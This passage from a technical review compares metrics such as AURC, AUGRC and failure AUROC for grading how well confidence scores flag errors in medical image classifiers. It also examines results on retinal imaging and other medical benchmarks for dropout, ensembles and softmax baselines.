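Excess AURC, defined as AURC − AURC*, subtracts this unavoidable part. Its inventors intended it to measure only the quality of the ranking, regardless of the classifier's accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies that found that it still depends on accuracy. A random scorer has a failure AUROC of 0.5 whatever the classifier's accuracy, but its excess AURC is 0.095 at an accuracy of 0.90 and 0.179 at an accuracy of 0.80.

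AUGRC replaces selective risk with generalized risk and averages it over all coverages. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better. An AUGRC of 0.02 means that, averaged over all coverages, 2% of all cases are silent failures. Unlike AURC, it can be calculated from accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC alone:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

The formula for AUGRC can be derived by drawing two cases at random and using the second one's confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first case is wrong and passes the threshold. The first case is wrong and the second is correct with probability acc · (1 − acc), and the error then passes only if it has higher confidence than the correct prediction, which has probability 1 − AUROC. Both cases are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and the first then has the higher confidence half the time.

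### Should the grade include the classifier's accuracy?

Bernhardt and colleagues argued in 2022 that a confidence scorer's grade should not depend on the classifier's accuracy. An ensemble usually classifies more accurately than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve can be lower even if its scorer is no better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. They therefore graded scorers by failure AUROC and by the share of errors missed at a 20% false-alarm rate. For the same reason, they trained all their networks with dropout, including those that did not use it at inference. Some earlier studies had compared Monte Carlo dropout with a softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, which mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the scorer.

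Jaeger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Many scorers change the classifier and therefore the errors it makes, so each of these scorers is tested on its own set of failures. A scorer can then get a better grade because its classifier makes additional errors that are easy to detect.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and has a failure AUROC of 0.80. Its developers add a new confidence scorer that requires training the classifier differently. The classifier now gets 50 more images wrong, but gives those 50 the lowest confidence. If the other 100 errors are as hard to detect as before, failure AUROC rises to 0.87, the average of 100 errors at 0.80 and 50 at 1, even though the classifier is less accurate. AUGRC, for which lower is better, worsens from 0.023 to 0.028.

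Average precision, another common measure of ranking, has the same weakness when errors are treated as the positive class. Jaeger and colleagues note that it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes.

They also found the problem in published results. The paper that introduced ConfidNet reported that it detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes. The new benchmark confirmed this for failure AUROC, but dropout had also improved the classifier. On CIFAR-100, the figures were:

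| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 0.733 | 0.889 | 0.0727 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mean softmax | 0.755 | 0.875 | 0.0670 |

The AUGRC calculated from the first two columns is 0.057 for ConfidNet and 0.053 for dropout, so dropout does better on both joint measures. Someone who chose by failure AUROC alone would have picked the system that leaves more errors undetected on average.

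AUGRC and failure AUROC can rank scorers differently only when the classifier's predictions change. If a hospital has bought a classifier and wants to add a scorer without altering its predictions, accuracy is the same for every candidate. AUGRC then depends only on failure AUROC, so both measures rank the scorers in the same order. Maximum softmax, TrustScore and a ConfidNet trained on a finished classifier can all be compared this way. Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and Deep Gamblers can change the predicted labels, so the choice of measure can affect which method ranks first.

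In those cases, the joint measure is the better guide for somebody choosing a whole system, because patients are exposed to the classifier and the scorer together. Consider two systems:

| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0230 |
| System 2 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.0194 |

System 2's confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions less well than System 1's, but System 2 makes fewer errors. Averaged over all coverages, it lets through 19 silent failures per 1,000 cases, compared with 23 for System 1. System 1 would need a failure AUROC of 0.84 to match that without a better classifier. Because these figures are averages, System 1 could still be safer at the threshold a hospital uses.

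Bernhardt and colleagues' concern remains valid for a researcher who wants to know whether a new scorer is any good. AUGRC alone cannot show whether System 2's lead comes from its classifier or its scorer. Jaeger and colleagues accept part of this point by keeping the architecture and training fixed across scorers wherever the methods allow. Reporting accuracy and failure AUROC alongside AUGRC would let readers judge the scorer as well as the whole system.

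### How much should a confident error count?

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the joint measure. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, argued against it on the grounds that it gives too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence.

The table shows a constructed example in which three systems each classify 20 images. The second column gives the positions of the errors when the images are sorted from most to least confident prediction. AURC and AUGRC are averages over the 20 possible coverages.

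| | Positions of errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.065 |
| System B | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
| System C | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.088 |

(With so few images, AUGRC comes out slightly higher than the formula gives.)

Systems A and B have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but A's AURC is two and a half times as high. System C is worse than A on both accuracy and ranking, yet has a better AURC. This happens because A's most confident prediction is wrong. Its selective risk is therefore 100% when it accepts one image, 50% when it accepts two, and 33% when it accepts three, and these high values at very low coverage dominate the average.

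A hospital would hardly ever operate at such low coverage. If it referred 20% of cases, it would accept 16 images, and A would let through one error, B four and C five. AURC ranks A last even though A is much the safest at this coverage. If the hospital accepted only 12 images, A and C would each let through one error and B none. The best system therefore depends on the coverage, but the AURC ranking depends largely on results at the lowest coverages.

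*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an average of the errors, each weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than that error's own. In AUGRC, the weight is G, because an error counts once for every coverage at which the system accepts it.

| Share of cases ranked at or below the error (G) | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
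|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

Moving an error from the 90th to the 99th percentile of confidence doubles its weight in AURC but raises its weight in AUGRC by a tenth.

AUGRC already counts confident errors, which may be the most dangerous, more than others because they are accepted at more thresholds. AURC gives them additional weight because it divides by the number of accepted cases, even when that number is tiny. A hospital that plans to automate only the 5% of cases with the highest confidence can look directly at selective risk at that coverage. Traub and colleagues also suggest a partial AUGRC, which averages over only the coverages that matter for an application.

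The heavy weight on confident errors also makes AURC sensitive to wrong reference labels. Traub and colleagues compared the reservation score from Deep Gamblers with predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. Four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors caused the first four peaks in its risk curve. The researchers found ambiguous or wrongly labelled images among the most confident errors of both scorers. The classifier may have been right about such images, but each mismatch with the label still counted heavily against it in the AURC.

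This may affect medical test sets more, because they are often small and their labels can be unreliable. The breast ultrasound collection that Bernhardt and colleagues used has 780 images, with 156 (20%) for testing. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula for finite samples, one mislabelled image would add 0.036 to AURC at the top of the ranking and 0.004 in the middle. For AUGRC, the figures would be 0.006 and 0.003.

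Traub and colleagues then tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice. They recalculated an existing benchmark of 13 scorers on six datasets and compared the rankings under AURC and AUGRC on in-domain images. To check that differences were not due to chance, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set. Switching measures changed the three best scorers on five of the six datasets. On BREEDS, a set of everyday photographs sorted into broad categories, Monte Carlo dropout with mean softmax ranked third under AURC and seventh under AUGRC on the original test images.

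Only one of the six datasets, CAMELYON, is medical. It contains small patches of lymph node tissue, which the classifier sorts by whether they show cancer. On its original in-domain test images, each of the 13 scorers had the same rank under both measures. The general finding is therefore a good reason to distrust small AURC differences, but it does not show that the published medical rankings are wrong.

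AURC is still in use. Zhou and colleagues treat it as the leading measure and study how well a limited sample can estimate it. They prove that the usual estimates are biased in general but approach the true value as the sample grows. They also fine-tuned classifiers to minimise AURC directly. For one network on CIFAR-10, this gave an AURC of 0.045, compared with 0.050 after fine-tuning with the ordinary loss.

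### Calibration error and temperature

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, it was 0.02 for the calibrated model and 0.45 for the overconfident one, although both had the same failure AUROC.

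Two other common measures, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, combine calibration and ranking in one number. One form of the Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In the simulated pair, this score is 0.17 for the calibrated model and 0.44 for the overconfident one, although both would refer the same patients. Jaeger and colleagues add that these measures apply only to probabilities, so neither works for a scorer such as TrustScore.

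Jaeger and colleagues tried a published algorithm for setting a threshold without calibrated scores. It uses labelled validation images to find the threshold with the highest coverage at which selective risk should, with a stated probability, stay below a target. With a target of 15% on CIFAR-100, the limit held well on in-domain test images but began to fail when the images were corrupted.

Temperature scaling can improve calibration, but with three or more classes it can also change how images rank by confidence. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits, so confidence can fall more for an image with several moderately likely alternatives to its top class than for an image with a single close alternative. If the two images swap places in the ranking, failure AUROC can rise or fall, depending on which prediction is right.

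The effect appears to be small at the temperatures that developers use. Traub and colleagues' benchmark includes a scorer that uses temperature-scaled logits. They describe it as a version of maximum logit, but it is probably maximum softmax after scaling, because its results are so close to those of ordinary maximum softmax. On CAMELYON, both have an AUGRC of 0.00813, as the theory requires for two classes. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with many classes, the two values are 0.0482 and 0.0480.

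### Rounding and tied scores

The rounding effect described earlier, which lowers the grade of maximum softmax, came to light when Jaeger and colleagues stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space. The performance of maximum softmax dropped, and it did not fully recover at the standard 32 bits. These are the results for a vision transformer on in-domain images:

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
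|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, predictions affected by rounding | 82% | 15% | 0% |
| CAMELYON, failure AUROC | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| BREEDS, predictions affected by rounding | 80% | 53% | 0.4% |
| BREEDS, failure AUROC | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.944 |

On CAMELYON, 32 bits were enough even though rounding affected 15% of predictions. Rounding harms failure AUROC only when it creates ties between right and wrong predictions, and the most confident predictions probably included few errors. On BREEDS, the standard format lowered failure AUROC by more than five percentage points, which is larger than many published differences between scorers.

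The risk is greatest for networks that produce very high confidence. An older convolutional network had the same failure AUROC on CAMELYON, 0.892, in all three formats. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits, or dividing them by a temperature, before applying softmax. Converting is preferable with more than two classes, because a temperature can itself change the order of the confidence scores.

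Software that calculates AURC can also mishandle tied scores. If 300 of 1,000 cases have a confidence of exactly 1, no threshold can accept only some of them, so the lowest coverage above zero is 30%. One public implementation put the tied cases in an arbitrary order and calculated a risk after each one, which added noise. Another let the risk fall to zero below the lowest reachable coverage, which favoured scorers with many ties at the top. Jaeger and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that tied cases are accepted together and the risk keeps its last measured value down to zero coverage. AURC values from different papers may therefore differ because of the code.

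### What these grades hide when disease is rare

Failure AUROC and the usual forms of AURC and AUGRC use 0/1 error, which counts every wrong prediction equally. A missed cancer therefore counts the same as a false alarm, and a dangerous system can look good when the disease is rare. If 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, a classifier that always predicts "no pneumothorax" has an error rate of only 2%.

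A more realistic classifier might make 40 errors on these X-rays, missing 10 pneumothoraces and raising 30 false alarms. Suppose two scorers each accept 800 cases, including 10 errors. The first accepts 8 missed pneumothoraces and 2 false alarms, and the second accepts 2 missed pneumothoraces and 8 false alarms. Both have a selective risk of 1.25% and a generalized risk of 1%. If their rankings differ only in which errors are missed pneumothoraces and which are false alarms, their failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC are also identical. But with the first scorer, 8 of the 20 patients who need treatment are wrongly cleared without a clinician checking the result.

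Generalized risk can account for this by giving each error a weight. If a missed pneumothorax counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the average weight of silent failures per case is 0.082 for the first scorer and 0.028 for the second. Traub and colleagues say a good measure should allow a choice of error function, such as balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, but their own benchmark still uses 0/1 error. Zhou and colleagues also warn that accuracy often fails when classes are imbalanced, and they leave the question of how their AURC estimates perform on such data to future work.

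Another approach is to plot the classifier's own AUROC on the accepted cases against coverage. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, a benchmark on retinal images did this. Because this AUROC compares diseased with healthy cases, it does not reward a classifier for calling everybody healthy. Traub and colleagues object that it works only for two-class tasks. They also object that averaging it over all coverages brings back the problem of AURC, because a few confident errors again dominate when the system accepts very few cases.

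## What did the studies on retinal images find for dropout and ensembles?

The strongest early evidence for Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles came from photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, and screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to find it early. In 2015, a Kaggle competition released tens of thousands of these photographs from EyePACS, a US telemedicine programme. Specialists had graded each one from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced stage). Researchers usually reduce the grades to two classes, counting grade 2 (moderate) or above as disease that an ophthalmologist should see.

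### Referring the most uncertain eyes

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks on the Kaggle images and tested them on 53,576 others. They put dropout after every convolutional layer, with a 20% chance of switching off each unit. They ran each image through the network repeatedly, then used the average probability of disease as the prediction and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. For example, the network wrongly labelled one eye diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

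The network was right about 87% of the time when detecting any retinopathy, even mild. Referring the most uncertain 20% of images to clinicians raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%. Per 1,000 images, clinicians would receive at least 50 of the roughly 130 errors, compared with about 26 if the same number of images were referred at random.

Leibig and colleagues also measured the network's diagnostic AUROC (diseased against healthy eyes) on the images that remained after referral. Their test data included Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images that they had not used for training.

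| Test images and task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

A doctor might also find many of the referred images ambiguous. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of referred images came from patients whose two eyes had different labels, compared with about 8% of accepted images. The network processed only one eye at a time, so it could not have used this disagreement.

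For the comparison with softmax, Leibig and colleagues switched dropout off at test time in the same kind of dropout-trained network. They scored each prediction by its entropy, which is equivalent to maximum softmax here. Diagnostic AUROC improved less than with Monte Carlo dropout. On the mild-disease task, referring up to about 30% of images by softmax was worse than referring at random. The entropy of the averaged dropout output worked about as well as the standard deviation, so the advantage seems to come from averaging the passes rather than from the uncertainty formula.

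Leibig and colleagues attribute the poor softmax result to miscalibration, but miscalibration need not change the order of the scores, so that order must also have been poor. "Worse than random" refers to diagnostic AUROC, which can fall even when referral removes many errors.

Suppose a classifier assesses 100 eyes, of which 30 are diseased, and calls an eye diseased if the probability is above 0.5:

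| | Probability of disease | Number of eyes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.95 | 10 | Right |
| Diseased | 0.60 | 15 | Right |
| Diseased | 0.01 | 5 | Wrong |
| Healthy | 0.55 | 10 | Wrong |
| Healthy | 0.05 | 60 | Right |

Accuracy is 85%, and diagnostic AUROC is 0.83 because 25 of the 30 diseased eyes score higher than every healthy eye. Maximum softmax would first refer the 25 eyes at 0.55 and 0.60. Accuracy on the other 75 eyes would rise to 93%, but diagnostic AUROC would fall to 0.67 because the five confident misses would make up a third of the remaining diseased eyes. The drop is a useful warning about missed disease, but it doesn't show that softmax ranks errors worse than chance.

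### How much of the gain comes from better ranking?

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, also reported accuracy for each method. They trained small convolutional networks, with about 2.5 million weights, to detect moderate or worse retinopathy in the Kaggle images. Each method had nine training runs. Maximum softmax and Monte Carlo dropout used the same trained networks, differing only in that dropout averaged 100 passes at test time. They also tested mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns an average and a spread for every weight.

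The last column below is calculated from the accuracies. With dropout, for example, 15.5% of all predictions were wrong. After half the images were referred, 8.7% of the predictions on the remaining half were wrong, which is 4.35% of all images, so referral caught 72% of the errors.

| Scorer | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 30% referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Errors caught at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
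| Maximum softmax | 84.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 72% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 67% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 74% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 62% |

All the methods were about equally accurate before referral, so nearly all of dropout's advantage comes from better ranking. This is good evidence for dropout, but softmax was surprisingly weak, catching only 56% of the errors when random referral would catch about half. The classifiers were also not very accurate. Only 19.2% of the test images showed disease, so calling every eye healthy would have been 80.8% accurate.

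Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended this work with ResNet-50, a standard network about ten times as large. They tried at least 32 settings for each method and trained the best one six times. Their ensembles had three members, and dropout used five passes per network. These are the results on 42,670 EyePACS test images, with the last column calculated as before:

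| Scorer | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred | Errors caught at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 82% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 86% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 87% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 81% |

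Dropout and ensembles still detect errors better than softmax, but the difference is now small. At 50% referral, dropout catches 4 percentage points more of its errors than softmax does, compared with 16 points in 2019.

Higher classifier accuracy also accounts for part of the remaining gain. At 50% referral, about 20 silent failures per 1,000 images remain with softmax and 13 with dropout. If dropout had detected the same share of errors as softmax, its more accurate classifier would still have reduced the number to about 16. Better ranking therefore accounts for only about half the difference, and the split is similar for the deep ensemble.

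AURC, which also combines the two effects, was 5.1% for softmax, 3.2% for dropout and 3.5% for the deep ensemble. Band and colleagues trained the softmax network with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) instead of dropout, so some of dropout's gain may come from training with dropout. Bernhardt and colleagues addressed this objection in a later study on EyePACS.

### More severe disease

Band and colleagues also tested networks on more advanced disease than the training data contained. They trained on grades 0 to 2 only, with grade 2 as the diseased class, and then tested on 3,524 eyes with grade 3 or 4. All these eyes are diseased, so every error is a missed case.

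| Scorer | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 87.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Dropout clearly does best, missing about half as many severe cases before referral and giving low confidence to nearly all those it does miss. The deep ensemble is no more accurate than the single softmax network and does slightly worse after referral, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. Band and colleagues also found that the softmax network missed many severe cases with high confidence, so those cases would not have been referred to a clinician.

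A 50% referral rate in this table means that half of the severe eyes are referred. A clinic could not set a separate threshold for these eyes, because it would not know in advance which eyes were severe. When Band and colleagues ranked severe eyes together with the rest, AURC was 5.8% for softmax, 4.5% for the deep ensemble and 3.3% for dropout. The order, with dropout best, is the same as on ordinary images.

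### When referral stops helping

The networks trained on American EyePACS images did less well when Band and colleagues tested them on 2,929 images from APTOS, a collection from India with different patients and cameras. Dropout lost most of its advantage:

| Scorer | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Errors caught at 50% | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
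| Maximum softmax | 86.2% | 87.6% | 55% | 0.922 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 55% | 0.940 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5% | 92.4% | 70% | 0.942 | 0.674 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 87.6% | 88.0% | 52% | 0.941 | 0.623 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 75% | 0.914 | 0.930 |

The ensemble of dropout networks was the best system on American images. On Indian images, using its scores to choose which half to refer was hardly better than choosing at random. Mean-field variational inference was less accurate than softmax on the American images, but on the Indian images it caught a larger share of errors than any other method in the table.

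A hospital could easily miss this problem, because before referral every method had a higher diagnostic AUROC on the Indian images than on the American ones. By this usual test, a classifier would have seemed to work well at the new site. Band and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based referral fails here for most methods. The AUROC figures support this, but the deep ensemble looks better on accuracy, since it still removed 70% of its errors. Its low AUROC at 70% referral suggests that many of the diseased eyes it still accepted were ones it had confidently classified as healthy.

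Filos and colleagues tested the same change of country in 2019 and found that dropout helped. Referring half of the Indian images raised accuracy from 78.6% to 84.1% with dropout, and from 76.5% to 77.5% with softmax. The two studies used different networks and image processing, so it is hard to say why dropout helped in only one of them.

The choice of settings may partly explain this. Band and colleagues first chose each method's settings using only American images. They then repeated the search with a validation set that included 733 labelled Indian images, which they did not use for training. On the Indian test images, this reduced dropout's AURC from 11.1% to 9.2% and softmax's from 12.7% to 11.8%, while the deep ensemble's rose from 9.0% to 9.3%. A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own images may therefore get better results from dropout, though it would still have to train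 several networks to compare settings.

### Retinal comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer work doesn't always test whether a score finds errors. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (2025) applied Bayesian methods to DenseNet-121, another standard network, using images from APTOS and a second collection. It mainly reports test accuracy, including 97.68% for Monte Carlo dropout and 94.23% for mean-field variational inference. Accuracy can be used to compare the classifiers, but it doesn't show which method would select the right patients for referral.

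Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*. They collected more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets, covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages the centre of the retina. They kept the main part of each pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer, with 10% dropout. Maximum softmax and Monte Carlo dropout used the same trained layer, so the softmax baseline had the benefit of dropout training. The ensemble combined five of these layers.

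The table gives AURC (lower is better). DINOv2 is a network pretrained on general images, and RETFound-Green was pretrained on retinal images. The third configuration uses focal loss, a training method intended to improve calibration.

| Disease and network | Maximum softmax | Dropout, standard deviation | Ensemble, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy, DINOv2 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.165 |
| Retinopathy, RETFound-Green | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.155 |
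| Retinopathy, focal loss | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.164 |
| Glaucoma, DINOv2 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Glaucoma, RETFound-Green | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Glaucoma, focal loss | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.081 |
| AMD, DINOv2 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| AMD, RETFound-Green | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| AMD, focal loss | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.126 |

Dropout and the ensemble each beat softmax in only one of the nine comparisons. Many of the differences are too small to matter, but neither method shows the large advantage that Filos and colleagues found. When Jebeli and colleagues scored the ensemble by the standard deviation of its members instead of by entropy, it did worse than softmax in all nine cases, and none of those gaps is likely to be due to chance.

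This was a limited test of both methods. Dropout acted only on the final layer, whereas Leibig and colleagues had used it throughout the network. The standard deviation, like mutual information, is 0 whenever all passes agree, even if the image is borderline. The ensemble members shared all their image features, so they probably disagreed less than separately trained networks would. The results show that these limited versions of dropout and ensembles add little to softmax, but the full versions may still help.

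Jebeli and colleagues had more success with test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for 20 randomly altered copies of an image and uses their spread as the uncertainty. With DINOv2, it reduced AURC from 0.126 to 0.052 for AMD and from 0.078 to 0.042 for glaucoma, but raised it from 0.167 to 0.184 for retinopathy. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the predictions. With RETFound-Green, AURC for AMD fell from 0.162 to 0.072 even though diagnostic AUROC also fell, from 0.883 to 0.810. AMD was rare in these data, so averaging may have removed many false alarms while making the network worse at recognising the disease.

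For retinopathy, none of the scores would have allowed much automation. To keep the error rate among accepted images to at most 5%, a clinic could have accepted no more than 6% of all images with any of the methods. Band and colleagues' softmax network had met that target in 2022 while accepting half of its in-domain images, but it was more accurate even before rejecting any images.

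## Do elaborate scorers beat maximum softmax across imaging types?

The retinal studies up to 2022 tested scorers on one kind of image and mostly compared Bayesian methods. In October 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues published a benchmark covering six kinds of medical image and adding scorers such as TrustScore and ConfidNet. None of the more elaborate scorers consistently beat maximum softmax at finding errors.

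### Six datasets and nine scorers

Three of the datasets come from MedMNIST v2, a group of public medical image collections shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The others are BUSI (a small set of breast ultrasound images), the pneumonia X-rays from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) challenge, and the EyePACS retinal photographs.

| Dataset | Task | Image size (pixels) | Test images | Network |
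|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | Name the organ in an abdominal CT slice (11 classes) | 28 × 28 | Over 5,000 | ResNet-18 |
| PathMNIST | Classify patches of colon tissue (9 classes) | 28 × 28 | Over 5,000 | ResNet-18 |
| TissueMNIST | Identify the type of kidney cell (8 classes) | 28 × 28 | Over 5,000 | ResNet-18 |
| BUSI | Normal, benign or malignant breast ultrasound | 224 × 224 | 156 | ResNet-18 |
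| RSNA | Pneumonia-like opacity or none on a chest X-ray | 224 × 224 | About 5,340 | ResNet-50 |
| EyePACS | Moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, or less | 512 × 512 | 42,670 | ResNet-50 |

Bernhardt and colleagues compared maximum softmax with eight other scorers: DOCTOR, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG, DUQ, TrustScore, ConfidNet and a deep ensemble. They trained each network five times with different random seeds. They stopped each run when validation loss had not fallen for 15 epochs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

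The five ensembles were different groups of three drawn from the same five trained networks, so any two ensembles share at least one network. The spread between them therefore understates how much the results would vary if each ensemble used three newly trained networks.

### Equal training for every scorer

Training with dropout can itself improve a classifier, so Bernhardt and colleagues took their softmax baseline from the same dropout-trained networks, with dropout switched off at test time. They also used the same architecture for all scorers on each dataset. They name two earlier studies that did not match training in this way: the paper that introduced SWAG and a 2021 version of Band and colleagues' retinal benchmark.

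On EyePACS, Band and colleagues' dropout system was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than their softmax network. When another group gave both methods equal training, each had a diagnostic AUROC of 0.899. This suggests that most of the earlier accuracy gain came from the training and little from averaging several passes, although the two groups used different measures and settings.

However, unequal training cannot explain all the early evidence for dropout. Leibig and colleagues (2017) and Filos and colleagues (2019) also took their softmax scores from dropout-trained networks, and dropout still did better.

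The control also makes the benchmark less useful to a hospital assessing a vendor's classifier that was trained without dropout, because maximum softmax benefited from dropout training throughout. The same applies to the 2023 benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, who also trained all their models with dropout. SWAG and DUQ each need their own training, so no control could make the training identical for them.

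### Better than chance, with many errors missed

Bernhardt and colleagues show failure AUROC and the share of errors missed at a 20% false-alarm rate as box plots for each dataset. They report failure AUROC above 0.75 for all six datasets, where random scores would give 0.5, and describe the share of missed errors as very high for most of them.

These two findings are compatible. If the scores of right and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate misses about 46% of errors at a failure AUROC of 0.75, 36% at 0.80 and 17% at 0.90.

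The consequences are worst when the classifier makes many errors. On TissueMNIST, the ordinary network misclassified about 337 of every 1,000 images. If its scorer had a failure AUROC of 0.75 and the bell-curve assumption held, the system would refer about 320 of those 1,000 images and accept 680. Referral would remove over half the errors, but more than one in five accepted predictions would still be wrong, too many for safe use.

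The methods that require more computation did not consistently outperform maximum softmax on either measure, though they sometimes improved the classifier. The table gives accuracy for the first four datasets and diagnostic AUROC for RSNA and EyePACS, averaged over the five runs or the five ensembles. DOCTOR, TrustScore and ConfidNet leave the predictions unchanged, so the softmax column applies to them too.

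| Dataset | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Laplace | SWAG | DUQ | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| PathMNIST | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.663 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.682 |
| BUSI | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.792 | 0.561 | 0.742 |
| RSNA | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.877 |
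| EyePACS | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.730 | 0.918 |

Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation have failure AUROCs within 0.006 of maximum softmax on every dataset. Their classifiers make about as many errors as the baseline, so it matters little that failure AUROC tests each scorer on a different set of failures.

It matters more for the ensemble, which improved classification on every dataset, though by only 0.002 on BUSI. On OrganAMNIST, the error rate fell from 9.8% to 7.9%, removing about a fifth of the errors before any scoring. This would help patients even if the ensemble ranked its remaining errors no better. For example, if failure AUROC were 0.85 for both systems, AUGRC would fall from 0.018 to 0.014, or four fewer silent failures per 1,000 images when averaged over all coverages.

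SWAG's gain on BUSI looks larger, at 0.740 against 0.792, but amounts to about eight of the 156 test images.

### Which errors the two binary tasks contain

On RSNA and EyePACS, most of the failures are probably false positives. Bernhardt and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave false positives on 20% of the validation images without disease. About a fifth of EyePACS eyes show moderate or worse retinopathy, so among 1,000 eyes the classifier would wrongly flag about 160 of the 800 below that level. With a diagnostic AUROC of 0.90, it would miss perhaps 35 of the other 200. A scorer could therefore get a good failure AUROC on this task mainly by detecting false positives.

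The cut-off also affects the baseline score. If the classifier reports disease whenever its probability exceeds 0.20, every prediction of "no disease" has a confidence of at least 0.80, including every missed case. A hospital with a confidence threshold of 0.80 or below would refer only eyes that the classifier had labelled diseased, and every missed case would be a silent failure.

At such a cut-off, DOCTOR and entropy no longer rank cases in the same order as the baseline, so any gap between DOCTOR and the baseline on these tasks may come from the choice of cut-off.

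### Where TrustScore, DUQ and ConfidNet had trouble

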